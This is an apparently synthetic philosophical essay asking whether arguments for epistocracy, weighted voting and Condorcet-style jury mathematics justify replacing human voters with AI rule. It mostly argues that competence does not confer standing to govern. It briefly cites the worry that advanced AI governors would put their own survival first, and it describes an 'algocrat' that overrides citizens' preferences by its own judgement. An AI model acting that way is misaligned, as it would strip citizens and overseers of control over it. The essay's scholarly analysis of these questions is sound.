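# Weighting human votes and replacing voters with AI systems: how far the case for epistocracy carries over

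## What is epistocracy, and what would replacing voters with AI mean?

Epistocracy is a system in which citizens' political power depends by law on their political knowledge or competence. The philosopher David Estlund coined the word, though he does not support the system, and the idea goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule. In modern democracies, by contrast, nearly every adult member of the polity (a community whose members share in making the laws they all live under) has one vote, and all votes count the same. Some writers now ask whether the reasoning behind epistocracy supports more than its defenders intend. If better judgement justifies giving some citizens more power than others, it might also justify giving power to an artificial intelligence (AI) system that judges better than any citizen.

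Jason Brennan, a professor at Georgetown University, is the most prominent defender of epistocracy today. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) calls a polity epistocratic to the extent that the law makes knowledge and competence a condition of holding power. By this definition, Plato's philosopher kings are an extreme case, and modern democracies are weakly epistocratic because they deny children the vote as incompetent. Brennan wants something in between. In the Los Angeles Times (2016), he writes that he would keep constitutional limits, judicial review and a bill of rights, but change how much each citizen's vote counts. He also distinguishes epistocracy from technocracy, in which small panels of expert bureaucrats manage society. On his account, technocracy concerns what a government does more than who governs.

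### The main forms of epistocracy

Plural voting gives everyone at least one vote and some citizens more. In 1861, John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for the better educated. However, Malcolm points out in *Epistocracy and Public Interests* that Mill would also have withheld the vote from people who could not read or do basic arithmetic. In a modern version, anyone who passes a test of basic political knowledge, such as the American citizenship exam, would get additional votes.

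Under restricted suffrage the same test would have harsher consequences. Citizens who meet the competence requirement may vote and the rest may not.

An expert veto leaves elections as they are and adds a body that can block legislation. Brennan's version is an "epistocratic council", which any citizen may join by passing a rigorous exam. Vandamme (2019), in *What's Wrong with an Epistocratic Council?*, considers this one of the most plausible rivals to standard democracy. No citizen loses the vote, and all citizens could have an equal say in deciding which competencies the exam covers. The council differs from an elected chamber mainly in that the public could not vote its members out.

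The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery has two stages. Before each election, a random draw excludes all but a sample of the citizens who could otherwise vote. *Democrats, Epistocrats, and the Enfranchisement Lottery* (López-Guerra, 2021) calls the people in the sample "pre-voters", because they can vote only after a process that teaches them about the options on the ballot, for instance by deliberating in small groups. He also suggests that fifty randomly chosen economics professors could score each candidate's economic proposals and report the scores to the pre-voters. Since a large enough random sample resembles the whole population, the draw should not favour any social group, and any change in the result should come from the teaching.

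In Brennan's "simulated oracle", everyone can vote. Each citizen states a political preference, takes a short test of political facts, and gives demographic details. A statistician uses this information to estimate what a public with the same demographics would support if it knew more, and the government acts on the estimate.

*The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2022) describes how the statistics could work, building on a method of the political scientist Scott Althaus. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, gives the probability p(k, x) that a person with test score k and demographic profile x supports some option. The probability is then recalculated for each person with k raised to the maximum score, K, and x unchanged. The average of p(K, x) over everyone is the informed level of support, and the "information effect" is the difference between that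 and the support people actually reported.

Ahlstrom-Vij tries this on the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on membership of the European Union. He uses a 2017 survey in which 2,194 people answered six knowledge questions and said how they had voted. If the respondents had been the whole electorate, Remain would have lost with 49.4 percent. In his model, Remain would have won with 54.5 percent if they had all had the maximum knowledge score. Althaus used American survey questions and found an average shift of 6.5 percentage points between reported and modelled opinion, which is enough to reverse many close majorities.

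These figures depend on what the modeller puts into x. If the profile contained almost nothing, the model would apply the same average correction to everybody. If it included people's political attitudes, the model could find no effect of information, because it would hold fixed the attitudes that information might change. Althaus uses characteristics such as income, race, religion, education and party affiliation, which is a defensible judgement. The method also compares informed people with uninformed people who share their profile, rather than observing the same person before and after learning. If people who follow politics closely differ from others with the same profile in some way that the survey misses, the model will count that difference as an effect of knowledge.

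Ahlstrom-Vij and López-Guerra disagree about whether the oracle is a form of epistocracy. Ahlstrom-Vij thinks Brennan misclassifies it, because everyone can still vote, and prefers the name "modelled democracy". López-Guerra replies, in effect, that it still depends on a competency test. The mathematics suggests a third description. Once the model has its coefficients, it replaces each person's ballot with a probability derived from everyone's ballots. A citizen's vote then serves as evidence about what people of a certain kind would want, and no longer counts directly as that citizen's vote. The same technique is much less contentious as private advice, which voters can ignore. Cardiff University's *How to vote well*, for example, offers British voters an estimate of how they would vote if fully informed.

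### From AI candidates to an artificial sovereign

Under AI rule, an AI system's decisions bind citizens, and citizens' votes do not determine those decisions. Many proposals for AI in politics do not go that far. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes four, starting with the one that would change the least.

The mildest proposal is the AI candidate, which competes with humans for an ordinary office. In 2018 a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency, and developers in New Zealand built a bot called SAM for a similar purpose. The attraction is that software does not tire, is hard to bribe and can search large amounts of information quickly.

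A second proposal, from the physicist César Hidalgo, would give each citizen a bot that learns their views and negotiates laws with other people's bots. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a similar, more recent idea.

"Data democracy", which Lechterman takes from the writer Jamie Susskind, would supplement or replace voting with information that people generate anyway, such as their travel, purchases, searches, social media activity and even metabolic rates. Susskind imagines politicians consulting this information when they legislate. Lechterman observes that if politicians only process preferences, a computer might do so more reliably. He also doubts that the data measure the right thing, because what people click on late at night may reflect their vices better than their values.

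The last of the four is the artificial sovereign, which Lechterman calls the "algocrat". It would have access to citizens' preferences but would not have to follow them. It would decide when a preference is relevant and how to settle conflicts between preferences, and would ultimately act on its own judgements about justice and the common good. Only this option is AI rule without qualification. Data democracy comes close if it does away with voting, though its stated purpose is still to give citizens what they want.

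Lechterman calls the last case, the artificial sovereign, "algocracy", but "AI rule" is a safer name because "algocracy" already has a different and more modest meaning. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses it for government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions, and he explicitly sets aside the scenario of computers seizing control. A tax agency that lets an algorithm choose whom to audit is algocratic in Danaher's sense, even if an official approves every audit and voters can replace the government at the next election.

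### Who decides, and does the decider belong to the polity?

Both families of proposals fit on one scale, which runs from power that all citizens share equally to power that no citizen holds.

| Arrangement | Who holds the deciding power | Is the holder a member of the polity? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal suffrage | All adult citizens, equally | Yes |
| Plural voting | All adult citizens, some with extra votes | Yes |
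| Enfranchisement lottery | A random sample of citizens, after instruction | Yes |
| Restricted suffrage | Citizens who pass a test | Yes |
| Expert veto | Voters and their representatives, subject to a veto by citizens who pass an exam | Yes |
| Simulated oracle | A statistical model of citizens' votes | The voters are; the model is not |
| AI candidate in office | Voters, who choose an AI system for a post | The voters are; the AI is not |
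| Personal bots | Bots that act on each citizen's views | The citizens are; the bots are not |
| Data democracy | A system that infers and combines preferences | No, though its data come from members |
| Artificial sovereign | The AI system itself | No |

How much computing an arrangement uses is a poor guide to how much it interferes with the ballot. The simulated oracle needs nothing more advanced than regression, yet it interferes more than an AI candidate does, because the candidate takes office only if people vote for it. The sharper difference is between arrangements in which citizens' votes or preferences settle the answer and those in which neither does.

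Estlund thinks of epistocracy as power for a stable group of generally wiser people. Danaher, following the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, widens this to any part of the population that gets power because it knows better, even if it knows better only for a while or only about certain decisions. The artificial sovereign would also take power because of its superior knowledge, but it is not part of the population, as the rulers are even on Danaher's wider definition. Lechterman similarly notes that the algocrat would not live among citizens as a member of human society.

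### Replacing voters and replacing officials

Surveys about AI in government also tend to blur the distinction between replacing politicians and replacing voters. In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain found that 51 percent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was 31 percent among Britons, 40 percent among Americans and above 75 percent among Chinese respondents. Lechterman reads the results as evidence of a strong attraction to the idea. However, the results concern only politicians, and someone who would gladly replace a legislator with AI may still want to vote on whether the AI stays in office.

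Voters and officials do different jobs. According to Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, voters hold ultimate power in a democracy because they decide who fills the offices. Voting itself is a fairly narrow task. López-Guerra describes it as ranking a few alternatives correctly, or just picking the least bad one. He argues that ability beyond what the task needs adds nothing, just as a professional mathematician is no more competent than anyone else at adding single digits. Officials do far more varied work, which Lechterman says includes drafting bills, bargaining with other legislators, managing staff, sitting on committees and meeting the people a policy affects.

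An AI system's skill at drafting legislation is therefore weak evidence that it would choose governments well. Malcolm also stresses that a group with the vote can help remove rulers who neglect it, which gives rulers a reason to attend to its interests. A machine that ranked the candidates perfectly would not give the group that power.

Either replacement could also happen without the other. AI systems might run every ministry while citizens keep the right to dismiss them at the next election, in which case citizens would still hold ultimate power. Or an AI system might choose the parliament in place of the voters, while every minister is human. The second arrangement would take that power away from citizens, even though it would look more familiar.

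### Competence and standing

Competence is the ability to make decisions well. Standing is the moral right to make binding decisions for a group or a person. An example from López-Guerra shows the difference, though he uses it to make a point about competence. A parent must decide whether surgery is the best treatment for a child's brain tumour. López-Guerra's point is that the parent can decide competently without being a neurologist, by consulting several. But the decision is also the parent's to make. Suppose a neurologist who knows far more than the parent rightly judges that surgery is best, ignores the parent and operates successfully. Most people would still say that the neurologist had done something wrong, because knowing the answer did not give the neurologist the right to impose it.

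Estlund calls this mistake in politics the "expert/boss fallacy". Brennan, in an article that Econlib (2011) quotes, describes it as thinking that being an expert is sufficient reason to hold power over others. He agrees that this is a fallacy, but he also questions ordinary voters' standing to hold such power. In a democracy of n voters, each one holds 1/n of the power over everybody else, and Brennan asks who made any of them his boss, even to that degree.

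The medical example has limits. Parents decide for children who cannot decide for themselves, whereas voters decide for other adults. A parent's standing is also conditional, since in many countries a court can overrule a parent who refuses lifesaving treatment for a child. Even then, the decision passes to the court, which has its own legal right to make it, and not to the doctor who knows the most.

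To separate questions of standing from questions of competence, we will assume from here on that the AI system judges political matters better than citizens do and means well. Nobody has established either claim. Lechterman mentions bias, hacking and human manipulation as reasons to distrust the systems of his day as governors, along with the fear that more advanced ones would put their own survival first. These are serious worries about bad government, and an ignorant electorate or a corrupt council of experts would raise similar ones. Objections to an AI that governs well must rest on something else, and our assumption leaves open whether the system belongs to the polity, whether anyone authorized it to rule, and whether citizens could ever call it to account.

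## Which arguments for epistocracy carry over to AI rule?

Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes rule by a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, as the logical extreme of Brennan's case for epistocracy. Whether that is right depends on which argument for epistocracy is meant.

Some defences of epistocracy apply to anyone who knows best, while others concern how the members of a polity should share power among themselves. In the four arguments below, (M) marks each premise that mentions or presupposes membership of the polity.

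### From knowledge to authority

The oldest argument goes straight from knowledge to power. Estlund finds three tenets in it, which Brennan sets out in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*:

1. Some political questions have correct answers.
2. Some citizens know more of these answers than others do. (M)
3. When some citizens know more, this justifies giving them political authority over those who know less. (M)

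Two of the tenets mention citizens, but the argument does not depend on that word. An earlier version in Estlund's *Making truth safe for democracy* refers to "people" instead. Writing "people or machines" would make the argument no better or worse. The whole argument therefore carries over to AI rule, including any mistakes in it.

Opponents of epistocracy often attack the first tenet by saying that politics is a matter of preference. Estlund thinks this is a poor defence of democracy, because denying political truth is "deep and exotic business" and the case against authoritarian rule should not have to depend on it. He also uses "truth" in a minimal sense in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009). If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, so anyone who thinks that some laws are unjust already accepts political truth in this sense.

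Estlund adds that if a procedure only had to be fair, flipping a coin would do as well as holding an election, and would cost less. Yet hardly anyone would accept laws made by coin flip. He thinks this is because people expect voters' opinions to be at least somewhat intelligent, which makes sense only if some answers are better than others.

### Could a machine know the answers?

The philosopher Daniel Innerarity doubts that an AI system could ever satisfy the second tenet. In *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*, Innerarity (2024) argues that there is a limit on what AI is able to do in politics, as distinct from what it ought to do. People who hope for or fear a machine takeover of politics usually assume instead that it awaits only better data or more powerful computers. On his view, people and machines make decisions very differently, and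 people have the greatest advantage in the strictly political part of politics. He makes a related case in a later book, which, according to UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, rejects a "democracy of recommendations" that would use people's digital footprints to govern more effectively than elections and public debate.

If people are gifted at politics, political decisions can be better or worse, so Innerarity's argument is consistent with the first tenet. He disputes that a machine could decide as well as people do. The difference in method does not settle this, since chess programs choose moves in ways that no human could copy and still beat every human player. Politics, unlike chess, has no agreed definition of winning, and much of it is an argument over what to aim for. But human voters face the same disagreement, and few people conclude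 that no voter's judgement is better than another's. To rule out AI in principle, one would have to name an ability that good political judgement requires and show that no machine could have it or manage without it.

One could strengthen the argument by claiming that some political questions have no answer until people decide them. Suppose a town can afford either a concert hall or a sports centre, and either would be a reasonable use of the money. The town's choice may be part of what makes one of them the right thing to build, much as a career can be right for someone partly because she chose it. Data could not then reveal the answer in advance. This seems plausible for some decisions, but not for whether a vaccine works or whether a government may persecute a minority. Where it is plausible, the reason to leave the choice to the townspeople is that it is theirs to make. That reason rests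 on their standing to decide, so it would hold however intelligent the machine was.

A more practical difficulty is checking that the system has the right answers. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) discuss who should choose the norms that AI systems follow. They argue that because reasonable people disagree deeply about what is right, nobody can justify imposing a set of norms just by pointing to the correct theory. The developers of an AI ruler would still have to get its norms from somewhere. If they asked experts in ethics, they would already be relying on a kind of epistocracy. They could instead ask the people whom the system would affect, but then it would be harder to explain why the system should be thought to know better than those people.

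### Why the expert is not the boss

Estlund accepts the first two tenets and rejects the third, which rests on the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government's authority, so something other than consent has to justify it, and expertise alone cannot.

Estlund thinks that knowledge is not enough for authority, because a justification for political power has to be acceptable to everyone except people whose objections carry no moral weight, such as those who believe that their race has a right to rule others. On his view, even if one religion were true and its truth had consequences for the law, its followers' knowledge would not entitle them to rule everyone who mistakenly doubted it. An AI system might be in the same position. It could be right about what the law should be, and many reasonable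 people could still doubt that it was.

However, if the system built up such a good record that every reasonable person accepted its superiority, this part of Estlund's objection would no longer apply, and his own defence of democracy might even begin to favour AI rule. He holds that democratic laws have authority because democracy is the most accurate of the generally acceptable procedures. He also holds that a government can have authority over people who never consented, if it would have been wrong for them to refuse. A defender of AI rule could say that an accurate and trusted system meets both conditions. The weak point in this argument is that people can accept that a system is accurate without accepting it as a ruler.

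Arguments for believing AI systems likewise don't establish that people should obey them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) describes a view called AI Preemptionism, on which people should let the output of a recognised AI authority replace their own reasons. The argument for it is that following a source that reliably outperforms you is your best way to reach a correct view. A citizen could accept all of this and still keep her vote. She would believe what the system told her about a proposed tax, and then vote accordingly.

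The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's "service conception" offers a way to bridge the gap. It holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not understand the authority's reasoning, but Rost points out that they must still be able to judge its record, which may be impossible if an AI system is far more capable than they are. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises the similar worry that nobody will seem qualified to reject the judgement of a system with a reputation for superintelligence.

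*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) gives another reason why expertise seldom leads to political authority. It argues that citizens in a diverse society usually either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains authority over the whole polity. This objection is weaker against AI because one system might outperform the best economist, the best doctor and the best general in their own fields, and it could explain its directives to anyone who asked. Yet citizens with different aims could still have reason to obey different systems.

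Even a ruler that never made a mistake could produce worse results than voters do. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, observes that the available options may depend on who chooses. Suppose that voters can carry out policies worth 6, 8 or 10, and they pick the one worth 8. An AI ruler might get less cooperation from the public and be able to carry out only policies worth 3, 5 or 7, so it would achieve 7 even by choosing perfectly. The AI could just as easily have the better options, but we can't tell whether it does from its superior judgement alone. This is a problem for any argument from outcomes, including the one that Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, extends from randomly selected legislatures to AI.

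### The right not to suffer incompetent rule

Brennan tries to avoid the expert/boss fallacy by arguing about who should not have power. He imagines three juries. The first pays no attention to the trial and convicts the defendant. The second convicts because of wishful thinking and conspiracy theories, and the third because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan thinks enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust even if the defendant were guilty, because the jury reached its decision in an unacceptable way. It also wouldn't comfort the defendant to hear that most other juries are careful.

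He compares the jurors with a physician who asks a witchdoctor what to prescribe. The witchdoctor reads the answer in some alphabet soup, and by luck it may be the right drug. The physician has still done wrong by exposing the patient to that risk. Brennan concludes that people have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high and they cannot walk away, and he applies the same principle to elections:

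1. A body that forces high-stakes decisions on people must be competent and reasonable, and must make each decision competently and reasonably.
2. Voters choose the governments that force such decisions on everyone, including children and people who voted the other way.
3. Under universal suffrage, voters often choose incompetently or unreasonably.
4. So it is unjust to give everyone the vote.

None of these premises requires the decision-maker to belong to the polity, so if the argument succeeds against universal suffrage, it succeeds whether the alternative is a voter exam or a machine. But forbidding incompetent rule is weaker than requiring the most competent ruler, just as a law against unqualified surgeons does not require the best surgeon to perform every operation. Brennan says that his principle leaves open whether anyone should be a boss at all. Rost's description of AI rule as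 the extreme of Brennan's position therefore fits the argument from knowledge to authority better than it fits this one.

The distinction would matter less if the standard of competence rose as better alternatives became available. A surgeon who used the best methods of 1950 might be negligent today. Similarly, if a reliable AI system were available, someone could argue that leaving decisions to any group of humans exposed people to undue risk. Brennan's principle would then disqualify every human voter, however well informed. But his examples suggest a lower and more stable standard. His jurors are bad because they ignore the evidence or decide out of prejudice, and a jury that weighs the evidence carefully does not become incompetent because a machine could weigh it better.

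The third premise also needs evidence. Brennan cites research on voters' failings, such as punishing politicians for bad weather, but does not claim to have proved that incompetence is widespread. Estlund is more cautious about what such research shows. He notes that parents also do badly when pollsters ask them about raising healthy and educated children, but that it is not absurd to think many of them make good decisions anyway.

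Membership matters more when Brennan defends his remedy. He answers the worry that an exam would permanently subject some people to others by saying that almost anyone could qualify with enough effort, and that even a three-year-old prodigy who passed should be able to vote. Under AI rule, citizens would have no vote to regain, however hard they studied.

### Mill's partners

Mill's case for extra votes starts with people who share an interest. Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, asks what should happen when two people have a joint interest in some business and disagree about it. One of them will have to give way, and he thinks it a greater injustice if the wiser person gives way to the more ignorant one. National affairs are a joint concern of the same kind, except that nobody has to give way completely, because an election can count everyone's opinion and give some opinions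 more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Everyone with a direct interest in a joint concern has a claim to a voice in it. (M)
2. A country's affairs are the joint concern of its citizens. (M)
3. When partners in a joint concern disagree, the opinion of the wiser or more virtuous partner deserves more weight. (M)
4. So every citizen should have a voice, and wiser citizens should have a greater one.

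Mill would have preferred to test education directly, through a trustworthy national system of examinations. Without one, he proposed to judge by occupation. Foremen, bankers, merchants and manufacturers might receive two or more votes after about three years in the work, as might university graduates and members of the professions. Anyone, however poor, could also earn extra votes by passing a voluntary exam. Turner, in *What justifies electoral voice?*, notes that Mill combined this plan with an urgent call to extend the vote to women and the working class. The two reforms are compatible if politics is a partnership, since many people with a stake in it had no voice and not all of those with a stake judged equally well.

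Every premise marked (M) is a problem for AI rule. If two sisters own a bakery and disagree about opening a second shop, and one has run the business for twenty years while the other joined last month, Mill would give the experienced sister's opinion more weight. If they then hire a consultant who understands bakeries better than either of them, they would be foolish to ignore her, and they might ask her to manage the new shop. But her knowledge does not give her a vote in the partnership, much less cancel theirs.

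A defender of AI rule could add the premise that the system is also a partner, with its own interests in how the country is run. That would give it a voice, but the citizens would keep theirs, and Mill insists that people with extra votes must never be able to outweigh everyone else. Alternatively, the defender could add that superior judgement gives even an outsider a claim to decide. This is Estlund's third tenet again, and if it were true, Mill's argument about partners would be unnecessary.

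Mill's first premise counts against AI rule, because citizens would still have a direct interest in their country's affairs but would no longer have a voice. He thinks having no voice differs in kind from having a smaller one. He writes that only a fool takes offence at the idea that some people's opinions deserve more weight, but that anyone may feel insulted at being treated as "a nobody". Elsewhere in the book, he writes that someone whom the state compels to pay taxes, and may compel to fight, should have "his opinion counted at its worth". He also says people with less influence must be able to understand why others have more.

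Mill allows excluding people from the vote to prevent greater evils, and this is the part of his argument most promising for AI rule. But defenders of AI rule would have to show that letting citizens vote is dangerous, not just that a machine could choose somewhat better.

### What is a single vote worth?

The last argument concerns the cost of losing the vote. Brennan observes that no one person's vote is likely to change the result of an election. This suggests that epistocracy takes little from the people it excludes:

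1. When many other citizens vote, a single vote almost never changes the result. (M)
2. A vote that almost never changes the result is worth little to its holder.
3. So a citizen who loses the vote loses little.

The first premise assumes that everyone else keeps voting, which they would not do under AI rule. Suppose that 1,000,001 people vote and one candidate wins by 600,000 to 400,001. The same candidate would win if any one ballot were removed, so each voter might lose nothing of value by losing only their own vote. But if every ballot were removed, there would be no election, and the voters together would lose the whole value of being able to choose a government. Adding up the individual losses therefore does not give the collective loss.

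Restricted suffrage, where citizens must pass an exam to vote, lies between weighted voting and AI rule. One excluded citizen may lose almost no influence over the result, but if the exam excludes most of a region or social class, politicians have less reason to care what happens to the people in it. The remaining voters can still dismiss the government, which nobody could do by voting under AI rule.

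Brennan distinguishes a vote's likely effect from the power it confers. He says that each voter has the status of someone authorized, together with others, to make fundamental political decisions, and that if a vote were not a form of power, restricting the suffrage would disempower nobody. His own complaint against democracy also depends on this point, because if it matters that each fellow citizen holds 1/n of the power over him, it also matters when they lose it.

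The small effect of each vote supports AI rule in a different way. Brennan argues that voters have little incentive to study politics because the effort outweighs what their one vote is likely to achieve. An AI system would not face this trade-off when comparing party programmes. This helps explain why it might choose better than voters do, but they would still lose just as much by giving up the choice.

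Part of that loss may belong to the people as a whole. Donahue argues in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025) that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rule. His own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to individuals, enough opportunity to build a record of moral achievement. If a country votes to abolish the death penalty, its citizens have achieved something together that they could not take credit for if a machine had ordered it. It is hard to weigh that achievement against better laws. A prisoner awaiting execution would have good reason to prefer a machine's order today to the chance that her fellow citizens will eventually vote for abolition.

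## Does the mathematics of weighted voting ever justify removing voters?

Mill thought that wiser citizens should have more votes, but he left open how many. For a narrow class of decisions, mathematics can determine the number, and the same method applies to an AI system, a banker or a graduate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Many arguments that democracies tend to choose well start from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. In the theorem, an odd number of voters (to avoid ties) choose between two options by majority vote, and one option is better whatever they decide. Each voter has the same competence p, the probability of picking the better option. If p is above one half and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability that the majority is right approaches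 1 as the group grows.

If each of n voters independently has probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k that makes a majority, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. When p is 0.55, a single voter is right 55 percent of the time, and the majority in a group of three is right 57.5 percent of the time. This rises to about 84 percent for a group of 101 and about 99.9 percent for a group of 1,001. As a group grows, the share of its members who are right tends to get closer to p, so even a p slightly above one half makes the majority in a large enough group almost certain to be right. For the same reason, the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong if p is below one half.

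### How much should the best voter's vote count?

Condorcet's voters are all equally competent. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, asked how a group should decide when its members differ in ability. Their answer was to give a voter of competence p the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), add up the weights on each side, and choose the heavier side. No other rule makes fewer mistakes, provided that:

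1. There are two options, and one is correct however people vote.
2. Before anyone votes, each option is equally likely to be correct.
3. Both possible mistakes are equally costly.
4. All the voters have the same goal and vote for the option they think will achieve it.
5. Whoever sets the weights knows each voter's competence, which is the same whichever option is correct.
6. Voters are right or wrong independently of one another.

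The formula uses a logarithm because independent pieces of evidence combine by multiplying their odds, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The odds that a voter is right are p/(1 − p). A citizen with competence 0.55 has odds of 11 to 9 and so a weight of 0.20. An AI system with competence 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1 and a weight of 4.60. If 22 citizens all disagree with the AI, the odds in their favour are about 83 to 1, which is less than 99 to 1, so the AI should win. If one more citizen joins them, their odds rise to 101 to 1, and they should win.

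On a committee of 22 such citizens and the AI, the citizens' votes would therefore never affect the result. So the mathematics does sometimes support letting one member decide. *Performance evaluation of some special classes of weighted majority rules* gives exact conditions under which following a single expert is best, and *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives them for a majority vote among only the most competent members.

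But including someone with the right weight never makes a group less accurate, although including someone with too much weight can. If the AI and two citizens have one vote each, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time, because the two citizens can outvote the AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats this dilution as the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. Removing the two citizens would restore the AI's 99 percent, but so would giving all three the correct weights. The formula gives a weight of zero only to people whose competence is exactly one half. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, since the group can learn from that person's vote by doing the opposite.

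In a large electorate, the AI's vote hardly affects the result. If 100,001 independent citizens with competence 0.55 vote alongside it, the correct option will usually lead by about 10,000 votes, and the AI's vote is worth fewer than 23 of theirs. The chance that most citizens are wrong is less than one in 10^200. To justify overturning a lead of 10,000 votes, the AI would need an error rate below one in 10^800.

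These calculations also assume that the competences are known. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies the case where competences must be estimated from past answers, and shows that no single rule is then best for all possible competences. Small errors in the estimates can change the AI's advantage a lot. If the citizens' true competence were 0.51, the AI should outweigh 114 of them instead of 22. An AI that answered every test question correctly would have an estimated competence of 1 and an infinite weight, so it would decide every vote alone, even if the test was short.

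Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule for cases where there is little evidence of voters' competence. It weights each voter by estimated competence minus one half. If the estimates were 0.55 for each citizen and 0.99 for the AI, the weights would be 0.05 and 0.49, and the AI would outweigh only nine citizens voting together. In politics, it is also hard to decide what to put on the test, because people often disagree about which past decisions were correct.

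The assumption that both kinds of mistake are equally bad matters too. If wrongly approving a dangerous drug is worse than wrongly rejecting a safe one, a simple majority may be the wrong threshold. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) found that choosing the threshold according to how bad each mistake is reduced the losses of AI committees by about 13 percent compared with majority voting.

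### When everyone is misled at once

No real electorate is wrong less than once in 10^200 elections. The least realistic assumption is that votes are independent. A secret ballot prevents one person's vote from influencing another's, but voters may still have read the same newspapers and heard the same false rumour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes like these usually make voters right or wrong together.

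Suppose each of the 100,001 citizens has competence 0.55, as before, in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, misleading evidence lowers everyone's competence to 0.45. Within each kind of case, citizens still make mistakes independently. A citizen's average competence falls only from 0.55 to 0.54, but the majority is almost always wrong in the tenth case. It is therefore right about 90 percent of the time, however many more citizens vote.

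The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more realistic version of the jury theorem, in which a very large group is right when the shared evidence points towards the truth and right half the time when it points neither way. A bigger electorate can correct individual mistakes but not the errors that arise when the evidence misleads most people.

The AI, with competence 0.99, is now more accurate than the majority. If the citizens prefer one option by 55 to 45, the odds that they are right are only 9 to 1. The electorate as a whole has a weight of ln(9), or 2.20, about the same as 11 independent citizens. The AI's weight is still 4.60, so the most accurate rule would follow the AI whenever it disagreed with the public.

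The case for replacing voters on grounds of accuracy therefore depends on correlated human error. An AI can be far better than every individual citizen and still worse than the majority, as an AI with competence 0.85 would be here. Without the shared error, even the AI with competence 0.99 would add nothing useful.

It also matters whether the AI avoids the citizens' mistakes, since it may have learned from the same newspapers. If it were right 99 percent of the time in ordinary cases but always wrong when the evidence misled the public, its overall accuracy would be 89.1 percent, slightly below the majority's.

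Even if the AI's mistakes are independent of the public's, citizens' votes still help identify when the AI is more likely to be wrong. In the example, the AI is wrong in about one in 900 cases when the majority agrees with it, but in one in 12 when the majority disagrees. A government that abolished voting would no longer know which of the AI's decisions to check most carefully.

Another option is to improve the evidence. If better journalism or public deliberation reduced the misleading cases from one in ten to one in 200, the majority would be right about 99.5 percent of the time and would again do better than the AI. But while deliberation gives each person more sources, it can also make people's sources more alike, so more people will make the same mistake if those sources are bad.

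### Do voters' mistakes cancel out?

Defenders of democracy can reply that most mistakes are random and cancel out, an idea called the "miracle of aggregation". If 2,000 of the 100,001 citizens always know the right answer and the others choose by tossing a coin, the coin-tossers will split almost evenly. The informed citizens will then nearly always decide the result, so the electorate can be reliable even though 98 percent of it knows nothing.

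But this fails if the uninformed voters are even slightly biased. If 52 percent of them prefer the wrong option, they give it a lead of about 3,900 votes, which the 2,000 informed citizens cannot overcome. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) reaches a similar result by treating voters' competences as uncertain. Depending on which way the evidence about competence points, the theorem's conclusion holds almost surely or almost never, and the majority may be almost sure to choose wrongly.

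Althaus and Ahlstrom-Vij estimate how opinion would change if people knew more, and their results are some evidence of a bias. If ignorance only added random votes, informing everyone should increase the lead of whichever option was already ahead. In Ahlstrom-Vij's model of the Brexit referendum, the lead instead passes from Leave to Remain. The research Brennan cites on voters who punish politicians for bad weather also suggests shared error, since a drought affects many voters in the same place at once.

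There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. Even if the models measure the effect of knowledge correctly, a change in opinion is a correction only if the informed opinion is right, and some of the change may reflect the interests or values of people who follow politics. Voters may also be like Estlund's parents, who do badly in surveys but still make reasonable choices, especially between only two parties.

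It is also hard to find a group free of the bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people without a university education might be as competent as graduates or more so, which would make excluding them a mistake even on grounds of accuracy. People who pass a political knowledge test might also share blind spots.

Voters probably make some systematic mistakes. But we would need to know how often most of them choose the worse option, and whether an AI system would do so less often. We cannot learn either from information effects or surveys of political knowledge.

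### Would several AI systems be better than one?

Adding copies of a single AI system does not provide the reliability that an electorate may gain from differences among its members. If 100 identical copies receive the same evidence and run in the same way, they will all give the same answer, so the other 99 answers add nothing to the first. Giving each copy a weight of 4.60 would let them outweigh 2,289 united citizens, although together they should outweigh only 22. This redundancy would matter a great deal if every copy had a citizen's vote.

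Developers can make copies of a model vary by adding some randomness to their answers, but this helps little. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which judged, among other things, whether factual claims, mathematical solutions and computer programs were correct. When they ran the same model several times with some randomness, the estimated correlation between its errors had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking the majority answer from three runs barely reduced the losses from mistakes.

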